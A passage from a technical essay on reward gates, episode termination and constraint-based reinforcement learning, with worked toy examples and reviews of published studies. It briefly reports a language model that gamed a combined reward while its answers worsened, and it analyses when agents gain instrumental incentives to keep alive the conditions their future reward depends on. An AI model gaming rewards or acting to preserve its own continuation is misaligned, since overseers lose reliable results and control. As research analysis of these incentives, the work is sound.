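If wilting ends the episode, the robot loses all its remaining reward. If the tree can recover, the robot loses only 1.8, so it will let the tree wilt briefly for a small gain. But a reversible gate also gives the robot a strong reason to revive the tree. Watering leads back to a state worth 91.1, and the robot gives up no reward to do it, because packing crates earns nothing while the tree is wilted.

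With the bonus, the robot does give up reward when it waters, since it could be packing crates for full reward instead. A bonus of 1 is enough to make watering worthwhile, but with a bonus below about 0.12, the robot would leave the tree wilted for good.

A bonus and a gate differ most when there is no work to do. If the lorry stops coming, $f$ is zero, and it stays zero whether the gate multiplies it by 1 or by 0. Under a gate, the robot then has no reason to look after the tree, whereas the bonus still makes a tree in leaf worth 91.1. But a gate becomes more protective as the work becomes more valuable. If every crate earned 2 instead of 1, the robot would still need 2.7 crates to justify diverting the water under the reversible gate, but under the bonus it would need only 3.5 instead of 4.4.

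The graded gate covers the range between a wilted tree having no consequence and a wilted tree ending the episode. If a wilted tree carries no risk, diverting is worthwhile whenever the robot can pack more than one crate by doing so. At a 5% risk per step the robot needs 7.8 crates, and at 100% it needs 16.8, the same as if the episode ended.

### Gates that never reopen

Suppose crates earn nothing while the tree is wilted, and a wilted tree never recovers. Then $W = 0$ and $V$ falls to 16.8, the same values as when wilting ends the episode.

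This holds for any irreversible gate. Under any policy, the gated process gives the same rewards with the same probabilities as a process that moves to a zero-reward absorbing state when $C$ fails. Both give only zeros after the failure, even if the robot in the gated process goes on packing for years. Every policy therefore has the same return in both processes, so the same policies are optimal.

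A designer can also make a gate irreversible when the condition itself is not, by multiplying the reward by all the indicators so far:

$$R_{t+1} = \Bigl(\prod_{k=0}^{t} \mathbb{1}[C_k]\Bigr) f(S_t, A_t)$$

A single failure then ends the reward permanently, even if the tree has leaves again the next day. The state has to record whether $C$ has ever failed, because two robots beside equally healthy trees may have very different future rewards.

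### Adding conditions and multiplying them

A designer who wants several conditions to hold at once can multiply their indicators, so that the reward is zero if any condition fails. If the designer adds the indicators instead, a condition that holds can make up for one that fails. This difference matters in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025), which studies foraging agents in ForageWorld, a modified version of the benchmark game Craftax. The agent has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators on a grid of 96 by 96 squares. The episode ends when the agent's health reaches zero or after 100,000 steps, a limit agents rarely reached.

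The researchers write that the agent gets a positive reward only when its health, food, drink and energy are all above half their maximum. Their formula is

$$R = 0.1 \times \bigl(1 + \operatorname{sign}(\text{health}-5) + \operatorname{sign}(\text{food}-5) + \operatorname{sign}(\text{drink}-5) + \operatorname{sign}(\text{energy}-5)\bigr)$$

where the sign is 1 above the threshold, −1 below it and 0 exactly on it. This is a sum, and it does not match the description. With two levels above 5 and two below, the signs cancel and the reward is still positive.

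| Levels above 5 (the rest below) | Reward by the formula | Reward under a strict gate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 |

Under the formula, raising any one level from below 5 to above 5 adds 0.2, regardless of the other three. Under a strict gate, the same change adds 0.5 if the other three levels are already above 5, and nothing otherwise.

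The rules of the game would also make a strict gate awkward. An agent can sleep only when its energy is below half, so every sleep begins with one level too low. Trained agents slept in about 26% of steps. A strict gate would give no reward at the start of each sleep, while the formula gives 0.3 if the other levels are high.

If the training code follows the formula, death is the only true gate in ForageWorld. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the value the study used, an agent that could keep all four levels high forever would have a return of 50. With two levels low, the return would be 10. Death gives 0, so staying alive is worthwhile in both cases. With three levels low, the return would be −10, which is worse than dying. This can happen whenever gated terms are negative.

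In a later article on the project, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) note that the objective contained no incentive to explore beyond the demands of survival. The agents still began in each new arena by making loops out from the starting point, each in a new direction, and later moved directly between food patches they had already found. They also survived about as long when the researchers made them unable to hurt predators, which suggests that they relied more on evasion than on fighting. We would expect this behaviour if food and safety are means to later reward. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the ending itself, because the formula also directly rewards good health and full stores at every step.

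A sum can represent a product if its terms are logarithms. Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, starts from a binary "alive flag" and sets the goal of keeping it at 1 for as long as possible. The chance of surviving many steps is the product of the chances of surviving each one, so its logarithm is a sum, and each step's reward becomes

$$r_t = \log P(\text{alive at } t+1 \mid s_t)$$

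In Yoshida's test, an agent on a 3 by 3 grid learned to keep itself alive. Its battery loses 1 unit per step and gains 5 when the agent eats the right object. The agent's chance of surviving a step is highest at a charge of 60 and falls as the charge rises or drops from there. The reward is 0 at a charge of 60 and −1.6 at 20. Eating the wrong object halves the chance of survival and subtracts 0.69 from the reward. A step that was certain to be fatal would have a reward of minus infinity, which no rewards from other steps could offset.

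When outcomes are uncertain, maximising Yoshida's reward may not maximise the probability of survival. Yoshida shows that the expected sum of logarithms is a lower bound on the logarithm of the survival probability, and maximising a lower bound can favour a different policy. Suppose one plan always gives a 20% chance of survival, and another is equally likely to give a 100% or a 1% chance. The second plan has the better overall chance, 50.5%, but its average logarithm is −2.3, against −1.6 for the first, so an agent with Yoshida's reward would choose the first.

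### Gates on language-model rewards

Designers of rewards for language models have faced the same choice between sums and products. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a model whose reward combined correct answers with good behaviour along the way. The model learned to raise its total reward while its answers got worse. The collection reports that this stopped once the behaviour terms counted only in proportion to correctness.

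*H²R* (2026), a reward design for mathematical reasoning, reports results for a similar change. A separate score rates the quality of the model's reasoning, and a hard gate sets the whole reward to zero if the final answer is wrong. The model's accuracy was about 45.7% with the hard gate, 41.3% when reasoning behind wrong answers earned some credit, and 39.1% with a plain sum. Without the gate, 34.2% of wrong answers received high marks for reasoning. The accuracy figures correspond to 21, 19 and 18 right answers out of 46, so if the test had only 46 problems, the model solved just two or three more with the hard gate than with the alternatives.

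A gate can also be too strict for the model to learn from. If the reward requires a correct answer and the model almost never gives one, good and bad behaviour almost always both earn zero. *What Broke & Why* recommends giving partial credit, starting with easier tasks or first training the model on worked examples.

Another remedy is to chain several gates so that each stage gives access to the next. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) does this for a spacecraft that has to catch a tumbling object and steady it. The reward for steadying counts only if the contact is well centred, so the craft cannot earn it by nudging the object with the tip of an arm. Centred contact requires the arms to be tracking the object, and tracking requires the spacecraft to be close. The craft can still earn a reward for approaching,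 so it has something to learn from before its first successful grasp.

### Ending the episode at the first violation

Engineers also use endings to enforce safety limits. They usually formulate the problem as a constrained MDP, in which the agent maximises reward while keeping a separate cumulative cost within a limit $d$. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) replaces the constraint with an ending. While the accumulated cost $b$ is at most $d$, the agent receives its normal reward. When $b$ exceeds $d$, the agent receives a termination reward $r_e$ and the process moves to an absorbing state.

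They prove that, for deterministic tasks of fixed length, the best policy in the new problem is the best one that respects the limit, if $r_e$ is low enough. A low $r_e$ is necessary because an ending by itself takes away only the reward still to come. In the packing shed, a robot that could pack 30 crates by diverting the water would do so, since the ending would take away only 16.8 in future reward. To stop it, the designer would have to set a termination reward below about −83. The penalty has to be this large because the tree can also wilt while the robot packs normally, so the penalty lowers the value of both choices.

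Sun and colleagues tested the idea in a maze where touching lava ended the episode. Their agent reached the goal safely in 10 of 10 runs on the easy version and 8 of 10 on the hard one, while the best of three other methods succeeded in 4 and 2 runs. Part of this success came from a recurrent network that summarised the agent's recent steps. They added the network because an agent whose episodes keep ending sees only a small part of the maze and has to generalise from that.

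In another experiment, Sun and colleagues separated the effect of ending an episode from that of a bonus. Simulated walking robots usually receive an "alive bonus" for each time step they stay upright, and the researchers removed it during training. The robots still learned to walk when a fall ended the episode, but failed to learn when it did not. The lost future reward may not be the whole explanation, because ending episodes at a fall also avoids spending training time on a robot lying on the ground.

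### Ending it only with some probability

Real robots have many limits, and an untrained robot breaks some of them at every step. If each violation ends the reward, the robot never gets far enough to learn anything. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, short for "Constraints as Terminations", therefore make the ending a matter of probability. At each step, a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 gives the chance that all reward stops from that step on. The objective becomes

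$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\left(\prod_{k=0}^{t}\gamma\,(1-\delta_k)\right) r_t\right]$$

This is the graded gate, with $\delta$ as the hazard. The simulation continues after a violation, but the learning algorithm multiplies the step's reward by $1-\delta$ and treats the step as an ending of weight $\delta$. The method assumes that rewards are never negative.

The value of $\delta$ depends on how badly the robot breaks each constraint $i$:

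$$\delta = \max_i\; p_i^{\max}\,\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{c_i^{+}}{c_i^{\max}},\,0,\,1\right)$$

Here $c_i^+$ is the size of the violation, or zero if there is none, and $c_i^{\max}$ is a running average of the largest recent violations. "Clip" keeps the ratio between 0 and 1. The designer chooses $p_i^{\max}$, the highest probability of termination for that constraint. Chane-Sane and colleagues set it to 1 for knocks to the body or knees and for excessive force on the feet. For the others, such as joint torque, they raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. Ten steps in a row at the worst level of violation leave 60% of the later reward when $p_i^{\max}$ is 0.05, but less than 6% when it is 0.25. The robot can therefore explore freely at first but has to be more careful later.

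The researchers trained Solo-12, a small four-legged robot, with more than 60 constraints. In simulation on flat ground, they compared the method with a penalty-based alternative and with two stricter forms of termination:

| Method | Total reward | Time over the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ending at any violation | 0 | none reported |
| Graded, but with $p_i^{\max} = 1$ for every constraint | 0 | none reported |
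| Penalty-based method (N-P3O) | 593 | 8% |
| CaT | 683 | 0.5% |

Sun and colleagues ended the episode at any violation, and this worked in their maze, where an agent could take many steps before it met any lava. Solo-12 violated some constraint at almost every moment when it began training, and Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that this is why it learned nothing under the same rule. They also tested the rule without the recurrent network that Sun and colleagues used, so their result is not evidence against the full earlier method.

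The researchers tested policies from four training runs on a real robot, using stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as the robot's body. The robot cleared an obstacle in 79% of attempts and exceeded its torque limit 0.5% of the time. In a second version, they also made the task itself, keeping to the commanded speed, a constraint, so that failing at it put future reward at risk. Success rose to 91%, but time over the torque limit rose to 1.7%. The largest difference was on stairs taken sideways, where success doubled from 42.5% to 85%. In the first version, where speed was an ordinary reward, the robot often did not climb them at all. The researchers suspect that the robot was more likely to try unsafe movements in the second version. If so, it was trading off one threat to its future reward against another, and a gate alone does not determine which condition a robot should give up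 first.

Because the formula for $\delta$ takes a maximum, breaking several constraints at once is penalized no more than breaking the worst of them alone, as *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) points out. If excess torque gives a termination probability of 0.2 and excess joint speed gives 0.1, $\delta$ is 0.2, and the robot gains nothing in that step by correcting only the speed.

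*Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) objects instead that the method gives no signal until the robot has broken a limit. In its version, the termination probability rises gradually as the robot approaches the limit. The drawback is that the robot can lose future reward while every condition still holds, so it will tend to stay further from the limit than the original constraint required.

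### A constant reward inside a gate

In a process that never ends, adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change how policies rank, because every policy gains the same amount. With a gate, the ranking can change, because the agent collects the constant only while the gate is open, which makes the constant in effect a bonus for survival. In the orchard, adding 1 to every reward on a living tree raises the value by 16.8 if the hazard is 5%, but by 50.3 if the hazard is 1%.

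Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, make this exact. They give each state and action a continuation probability $\alpha$, multiply the reward by it and replace the discount factor $\gamma$ with $\gamma\alpha$. This is the same device as $1-\delta$. If $J(r)$ is the resulting expected return, then for any constant $\kappa$

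$$(1-\gamma)\,J(r+\kappa) = (1-\gamma)\,J(r) + \kappa\,P_{\text{survive}}$$

where $P_{\text{survive}}$ is the probability that the reward is still running at a random time, with later times less likely in line with the discount. A designer who wants a certain level of survival can therefore raise $\kappa$ until the agent reaches it. Sometimes the reward already contains a suitable constant. A walking robot that has to save energy might receive 1 minus its effort at each step, and the 1 then acts as a reward for survival.

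In their experiments, $\alpha = e^{-\lambda(c_1 + c_2 + \dots)}$, where the $c$'s are the sizes of the violations and $\lambda$ sets how much they count, so violations add up, unlike in the formula with the maximum. The main test was making simulated human bodies walk with as little effort as possible while staying within limits on speed, ground force, joint torque and muscle use. The researchers compared their method with Effort Weight Adaptation (EWA), an existing technique that adjusts the weight on effort throughout training. They measured the share of the walking cycle that fell within one standard deviation of recorded human movement.

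| Simulated body | New method | EWA |
|---|---|---|
| 18 muscles, two dimensions | 75.9% | 75.8% |
| 22 muscles, three dimensions | 70.1% | 69.3% |
| 90 muscles, three dimensions | 62.9% | 64.6% |

The final quality is about the same, but the new method trained more steadily. On the 90-muscle body, it reached its best result after 21 million steps, compared with 90 million for EWA. Each figure is an average over three training runs at the best point found, so small differences mean little.

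Many learning algorithms penalize the agent for departing from a reference policy. Milosevic and colleagues also had to decide whether these penalties should stop when the reward stops. They continue in the method shown in the table, while a second method ends both together. The second method sometimes did better, reaching nearly 90% on the 18-muscle body, but its results varied more from run to run.

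Such a gate limits how often and how badly the agent breaks a rule, but it does not cap the total cost of the violations. Once an episode has accumulated a cost of 100 at $\lambda = 0.2$, its later rewards have a weight of about two in a billion, so raising the cost to 1,000 makes almost no difference to the agent. The survival probability can provably stay fixed while the total cost grows without limit. In tests on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark that sets a limit on total cost, the approach greatly reduced violations overall. On a task called CarButton, however, one of the two methods either exceeded the limit or lost most of its reward, depending on the setting. Since $\alpha$ only makes an unsafe action less attractive, an agent may still take one if the reward is high enough.

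### A passenger who can stop the car

In all these designs, the agent or its designer knows the condition. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, study the case where someone else decides when to end the process and does not explain why. Their model, the TerMDP, has an observer who adds up hidden costs $c$ as the agent acts. At step $h$ the observer ends the episode with probability

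$$\rho_h = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_h - b)}}$$

and the agent then receives zero reward until the end of the episode. The constant $b$ measures the observer's patience. At $b = 5$, the hazard is 0.7% per step for an agent with a clean record. After three mistakes that cost 1 each it is 12%, and after five it is 50%. In Constraints as Terminations, a violation raises the hazard only while it lasts. Here each mistake raises the hazard of every later step, even if the agent behaves perfectly from then on. Costs can also be negative, so good behaviour can win back some patience.

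An agent that knew the costs could add their running total to its state and use $1-\rho_h$ as its discount factor. Since it doesn't know them, Tennenholtz and colleagues have it estimate them from which steps ended an episode and which didn't. A step that didn't end the episode suggests that the total was still low. Where the estimates are uncertain, the agent assumes the lower cost, which encourages it to explore.

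They tried this in a driving game in which the agent earns reward for overtaking. In one version, a simulated passenger disliked it when the car picked up coins. In another, the terminations came from a model based on five people who had watched recorded drives and stopped them when they felt "continual discomfort". The researchers also used simple arcade games with hidden penalties, such as one in a version of Breakout for leaving the paddle in certain places.

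| Agent | Coins | Human passengers | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no allowance for terminations | 5.3 | 4.9 | 1.4 |
| Receives a fixed penalty at each termination | 5.9 | 7.4 | 0.5 |
| Estimates the costs and adjusts its discount factor | 8.7 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| Estimates the costs, with an ordinary discount factor | 6.9 | 5.9 | 0.5 |

The figures are average total rewards, without any penalties. The agent did much better when it used its cost estimates to work out how likely it was to collect each later reward than when it only estimated the costs. In other games the advantage was smaller, and in Asterix the best agent without cost estimates scored 0.9, compared with 1.0 for the agent that used them. Adding an explicit penalty for the estimated costs raised the score with human passengers to 11.8 but lowered it to 2.3 in Breakout.

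## When the limit gives an agent a reason to keep the condition true

An agent that stands to lose future reward does not always protect the thing that reward depends on. It weighs the future reward it would keep by protecting that thing against the reward it would give up to do so. In the packing shed, the robot let the tree wilt whenever the extra crates were worth more than the future reward it lost.

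Suppose the agent has two actions while the condition holds. The ordinary one pays $r$ and carries a hazard $p$. The protective one pays $r - c$ and carries a lower hazard $q$. Write $V$ for the agent's value at the next step if the condition still holds, and $W$ for its value if the condition has failed. The two actions are then worth

$$\text{ordinary: } r + \gamma\,[(1-p)V + pW] \qquad\quad \text{protective: } r - c + \gamma\,[(1-q)V + qW]$$

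Subtracting one from the other shows that the agent should protect the condition if

$$\gamma\,(p-q)\,(V-W) > c$$

The left side is the product of the discount factor, the fall in hazard, and the value the agent would lose when the condition fails, $V-W$. If the process ends for good, $W$ is zero and the agent would lose all of $V$. With the packing shed's reversible gate, $V-W$ was only 1.8.

An agent therefore has reason to protect the condition, and will act on it, if five things are true:

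1. Going on is worth more to the agent than the end.
2. The agent can affect the hazard.
3. It gives enough weight to later rewards.
4. Protection costs less than it gains.
5. The agent plans with a model of how its actions affect the ending, or has learned from experience that protection leads to more reward.

The inequality covers everything on this list except the last item, because it describes what the best policy does, and a real agent may not have found that policy.

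### The price of water

In the orchard, watering cuts the tree's hazard from 5% to 1%. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that only picks has a value of 16.8. Watering for one step would gain it $0.99 \times 0.04 \times 16.8 = 0.67$, so it should water if doing so gives up less than 0.67 of the step's reward of 1.

The same limit on $c$ holds if the agent waters at every step. Its value is then $(1-c)/0.0199$, or $50.3 \times (1-c)$, which exceeds 16.8 when $c$ is below 0.67. The two calculations agree because both policies have the same value at the $c$ where the agent is indifferent.

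| Discount factor | Value of a tree the agent only picks | Highest price worth paying for water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 6.9 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 16.8 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.80 |

If water were free from tomorrow on, the tree would be worth 50.3 tomorrow, and watering it today would gain 1.99, about twice the value of today's fruit. Protecting the tree today is worth more if the tree will be safer later, because the agent then has more to lose. An agent that expects to neglect the tree from tomorrow on has less reason to look after it today.

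Stripping the tree fits the same inequality. The agent gives up $h - 1$ by sparing the tree, and the hazard falls from 1 to $p$. With no natural hazard and $h = 5$, the agent should spare the tree if

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} > 4$$

which means that $\gamma$ must exceed 0.8. In general, it must exceed $1 - 1/h$. A natural hazard raises the threshold to $(1-1/h)/(1-p)$, which is 0.84 at a hazard of 5%. At a hazard of 20% the threshold reaches 1, so no amount of patience will save the tree. It would yield only five fruit on average, and the agent can have five at once by stripping it.

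An agent that knows when the lease ends strips the tree on the last day for any $h$ above 1, because the tree has no later value to it. One day earlier, with $h = 5$ and no hazard, the agent can strip now for 5, or pick now and strip tomorrow for $1 + 5\gamma$. Picking is better if $\gamma$ exceeds 0.8, the same threshold as before. An agent with $\gamma$ above 0.8 therefore picks for 99 days and strips the tree on the hundredth.

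Watering stops sooner. Suppose each watering subtracts 0.5 from the agent's reward, the hazards are again 5% and 1%, and the lease forbids stripping. The agent should water only if the tree will be worth more than $0.5/0.0396 = 12.6$ to it tomorrow. Near the end of the lease, too few days remain for the tree to be worth that much, so the agent waters for the first 77 days and stops for the last 23, even though its reward function is the same every day.

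### The incentive as a counterfactual

The left side of the inequality also measures the agent's instrumental control incentive on the condition. In symbols, the test that Everitt and colleagues use for such an incentive is that, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$ and some alternative decision $d$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\bigl[\,U_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D\,\bigr] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\bigl[\,U \mid \mathbf{pa}^D\,\bigr]$$

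Here $U$ is the agent's total utility and $\mathbf{pa}^D$ is what the agent observes when it decides. $U_{X_d}$ is the utility when $X$ responds to $d$ and everything else responds to the agent's actual decision. The definition covers a single decision, so it applies to one step of the tree, with all later choices fixed at the best policy.

Let $X$ be the tree's survival through the current step, and suppose each watering reduces the reward by 0.5. The best policy is to water the tree, and its value is 25.1. Now suppose that in the current step the agent still loses 0.5 for watering, but the tree is only as likely to survive as an unwatered one. The value falls to 24.1, and the difference of 1.0 equals $\gamma(p-q)V$.

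This calculation also shows that an agent can have the incentive without acting on it. If watering reduces the reward by 0.8, the best policy is to pick. The value would rise from 16.8 to 17.5 if the tree survived as often as a watered one while the agent went on picking, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the tree's survival. It still lets the tree go dry, because the incentive is worth 0.67, less than the 0.8 it would lose by watering.

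### Removing the premises

The agent has no reason to keep the tree alive if ending is no worse for it than continuing. If someone immediately replaces a dead tree with an equally good one, $V - W$ is zero and the agent won't give up any reward for water. If the replacement takes ten steps to bear fruit, the most reward worth giving up for water drops from 0.67 to 0.26. A designer can also make the reward independent of whether the tree survives. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding a recommender system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from its users' original preferences, so that it gains nothing by changing those preferences. Similarly, a fruit picker rewarded for what a standard tree would have yielded would gain nothing by keeping its own tree alive.

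A valuable future gives an agent no reason to protect a resource if the agent cannot affect the hazard. Everitt and colleagues distinguish the incentive to control a variable from the "value of control", which a variable has if the agent would do better if it could set it. The end date of the orchard lease has value of control, since the agent would earn more with a longer lease, but the agent has no incentive to control the date because it cannot change it. The same is true of the survival of a tree that another harvester is sure to strip tomorrow.

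At $\gamma = 0$ the left side of the inequality is zero, however large $V$ is. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proves the corresponding result about incentives. An agent trained with its method, on one step at a time, has no control incentive on any later state or reward, while an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent has one on all of them.

Even when all the other premises hold, an agent may have no reason to protect the resource if doing so means giving up too much reward. Biologists describe a similar trade-off as the asset-protection principle, by which animals with more future reproduction to lose should take fewer risks. *Life stage shapes condition-dependent foraging under predation risk in an electric fish* reports that adult sand knifefish in poor condition took more risks under moonlight than those in good condition, while juveniles showed no detectable pattern. The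 researchers could not rule out that part of the difference between the age groups came from how long they had manipulated each group's condition. A fish in poor condition has less to protect, and it may also gain more from each meal and so give up more by staying safe. The behaviour therefore fits the inequality but does not show whether the lower value of what the fish protects matters more than the food it would give up.

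### Knowing that protection works

A learning agent can protect the tree without any concept of death. If it has tried both actions often enough, it will estimate a higher value for watering whenever watering gains more reward than it gives up. But small differences in the death rate take many tries to detect. The agent would need to try each action about 140 times before the gap between a 5% and a 1% death rate was twice its standard error, and it would lose eight or nine trees in the process.

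There is also a theoretical reason to expect capable agents to know what their actions lead to. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that can pursue any goal made up of as many as $n$ sub-goals. They assume that the agent succeeds with at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible probability. They then prove that, from the agent's choices alone, one can calculate an estimate $\hat P$ of every transition probability $P$ in its environment, with

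$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method asks the agent to choose between two goals and uses the choice to infer which one is more likely to succeed. Richens and colleagues prove that no such procedure can recover anything useful from agents that care only about the immediate outcome of their next action. A short-sighted agent may therefore lack both the motive and the knowledge needed to protect the resource. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random or see only part of their environment.

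One limit of the theorem, for this premise, is that its guarantee can be too weak when events are rare. Suppose an agent has $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, meaning it is at least 90% as likely as the best agent to complete goals with 101 parts. If one tree has a hazard of 5% and another has a hazard of 1%, the bound allows errors of 0.032 and 0.015. These add up to 0.047, which is more than the 0.04 gap between the hazards, so the theorem does not guarantee that the agent's choices even reflect which tree is safer.

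The other limit is that Richens and colleagues assume every state can be reached from every other, which is false if a tree can die permanently. Their result applies directly to a wilted tree that can recover, but it supports the premise only by analogy when the ending is permanent.

### Two agents and one supply of food

In one food-sharing experiment, the agents could have kept the episode from ending by giving up very little, but they did not, which seems to contradict the argument. The experiment, from *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025), is based on studies of capuchin monkeys that share food through a mesh. One simulated agent, the Possessor, has food. The other, the Partner, has none and cannot act. Each agent's energy level is either High or Low. A High level drops to Low with probability 0.1 per step, and a Low level stays Low until that agent gets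 food. At each step the Possessor either eats, which makes its own level High, or passes the food, which makes the Partner's level High. If either agent stays Low for ten steps in a row, the episode ends.

The Possessor's reward depends on its drive $D$, a measure of how far its body is from the desired state. The drive is 0.05 when its energy is High and 3.00 when it is Low. The reward is the reduction in drive,

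$$r_{t+1} = \beta\,(D_t - D_{t+1})$$

where $\beta$ is a positive scaling constant. Eating when hungry therefore earns a reward, becoming hungry incurs an equal penalty, and staying fed earns nothing.

Yoshida and Man trained the Possessor under four conditions, with 20 runs of each. In two, the Possessor could observe the Partner's energy, and in two, its drive included half of the Partner's drive, which they call coupling.

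| Condition | Sees the Partner's energy | Partner's drive counts | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | no | rarely passes food, short episodes |
| Cognitive | yes | no | rarely passes food, short episodes |
| Affective | no | yes | passes food often, long episodes |
| Full | yes | yes | passes food mostly when the Partner is Low, long episodes |

Seeing that the Partner was starving did not make the Possessor feed it, although its starvation would end the episode for both.

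The result was similar when the Possessor had to carry food along a row of five squares. In one version of this task, the Possessor had to work out the Partner's energy from a simulated emotional expression. Pairs survived for about 350 steps in the cognitive condition, about 2,150 in the affective condition and between 2,600 and 2,800 in the full condition. A Partner that starts at its ideal energy level and never eats lasts 333 steps, so the Possessor did little or nothing to keep the Partner alive in the cognitive condition.

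Yoshida and Man attribute the result to the risk of passing food. A Possessor that eats is sure to be High at the next step, but one that passes may drop to Low. Eating is therefore better for its own energy level, whatever the probability of dropping. They made the same argument in an earlier version of the study, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024). They conclude that agents motivated by their own regulation need some form of coupling before they will help others.

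### What a sated agent can still gain

The reward formula suggests a more general explanation, which follows from a short calculation. In the discounted sum of rewards, each drive level after the first appears twice, once as the end of one step and once as the start of the next. Collecting the terms gives

$$\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\gamma^n \beta\,(D_n - D_{n+1}) \;=\; \beta\left[\,D_0 \;-\; (1-\gamma)\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{n-1}D_n\right]$$

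The weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{n-1}$ add up to 1, so the return is $\beta$ times the amount by which the present drive exceeds a weighted average of all future drives.

A sated agent's drive is already as low as it can be. The average of its future drives cannot be lower, so its return from continuing is at most zero. Ending the episode gives exactly zero, so continuing is never worth more than ending for a sated Possessor, and the first premise of the argument fails.

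If the episode ends after $T$ steps, the return becomes

$$\beta\left[\,D_0 \;-\; (1-\gamma)\sum_{n=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{n-1}D_n \;-\; \gamma^{T-1}D_T\right]$$

The weights still add up to 1, but the last drive now gets all the weight that would have gone to later ones. Ending the episode therefore gives the same return as freezing the drive at its final level forever. If the Partner starves while the agent is well fed, the return is the same as if the agent had stayed well fed forever.

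In the food-sharing task with $\beta = 1$, a Possessor that passes food once has a 10% chance of losing 2.94, which it can earn back by eating at the next step. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the value used in the study, passing food to help the episode continue lowers its expected return by only $0.1 \times 2.94 \times 0.01 = 0.003$. But a Possessor that always eats gets zero reward at every step once it is High, so it gains nothing from continuing the episode.

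Both explanations predict that the Possessor will keep the food, since any loss outweighs a gain of zero. Their predictions differ for other reward functions. Suppose the Possessor earned 1 for every step on which its energy was High. If it never passed food, the Partner would starve after about 20 steps and the Possessor's return would be below 20. If it passed food on every second step, neither agent would starve and its return would be about 95. Passing would be as risky as before but a far better policy, even without coupling or observing the Partner. Yoshida and Man's results therefore support the need for coupling when the reward is a reduction in drive, but not for self-interested agents in general.

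It is less certain that a learner would find this policy. The agents with coupling learned to pass food in the same training time, so the task was not too hard for them. But they received a reward of 1.47 immediately when they passed food to a hungry Partner. An agent that benefited only from the longer episode would have to learn from a consequence many steps later.

The calculation also covers a third task of Yoshida and Man's, in which both agents move around an open field. Either can have an accident that leaves it unable to move until the other brings food, so each might later need the other. Agents without coupling still did not learn to share. An agent near its ideal energy level can expect no positive return from continuing, because the reward for a rescue would at best cancel the earlier penalty for the accident. Its energy also drains at every step, which makes the expected return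 slightly negative and an early end mildly attractive.

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, use the same kind of reward to model animal motivation and prove a version of the first formula above. They conclude that maximising discounted reward is equivalent to keeping the body close to its ideal state. Their proof considers only paths that finish at the ideal state, so it does not cover a process that another animal's death can cut short. They also show that discounting is essential to the theory, because at $\gamma = 1$ the sum depends only on the first and last drives, and an agent that nearly starves along the way receives as much total reward as one that stays well fed.

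### Helping when nothing ends

In the coupled conditions, the reward function values the Partner's energy, so the agent's help is not evidence that it is acting to prolong the episode. *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (Sanyal, 2026) separates these two reasons for helping by letting the episode continue after the partner dies, to avoid hidden incentives from termination. The agent in this study plans by predicting its own internal state, and a parameter $\lambda$ sets how much the partner's distress adds to the agent's own.

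In a one-step version, the agent has an energy of 0.55 and the partner 0.20. The agent eats the food if $\lambda$ is below about 0.91 and passes it to the partner if $\lambda$ is higher. In a longer version, the agent has to carry food from one end of a corridor to the other. Without coupling, it ate the food itself, whether or not it had access to the partner's state. With coupling, it delivered the food at step 9, which left the partner with an energy of 0.27 instead of 0.02 and lowered its own from 0.745 to 0.605. It stopped helping when Sanyal disabled the coupling or replaced the partner's energy signal with a false one. When moving and staying alive used more energy, the agent did not help at any tested value of $\lambda$.

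Sanyal points out that when $\lambda$ is zero, nothing in the model connects the partner's state to the score the agent maximises. In the terms of Everitt and colleagues, there is no path from the agent's decision through the partner to the agent's utility, so the agent can have no incentive to help. Yoshida and Man's task has such a path, because the episode ends if the Partner starves, which cuts off later rewards. A diagram of that task would allow an instrumental control incentive on the Partner's survival, but the reward function makes the strength of that incentive zero for a Possessor that is fed and keeps eating.

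### Paying for the means

A designer who doubts that the inequality will hold could reward the protected thing directly, but this carries the risk seen in the three-state example of Marklund and colleagues. In that example, a reward of $M/20$ on the stepping stone could keep the agent from ever going on to the goal, which is worth $M$. Their formulas imply that this happens for any $M$ if the common state takes more than 19 steps on average to leave.

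Their general result concerns reward functions that mix up reward and value. Up to a change of scale and an added constant, such a function has the form

$$\hat r = (1-b)\,r + b\,V_*$$

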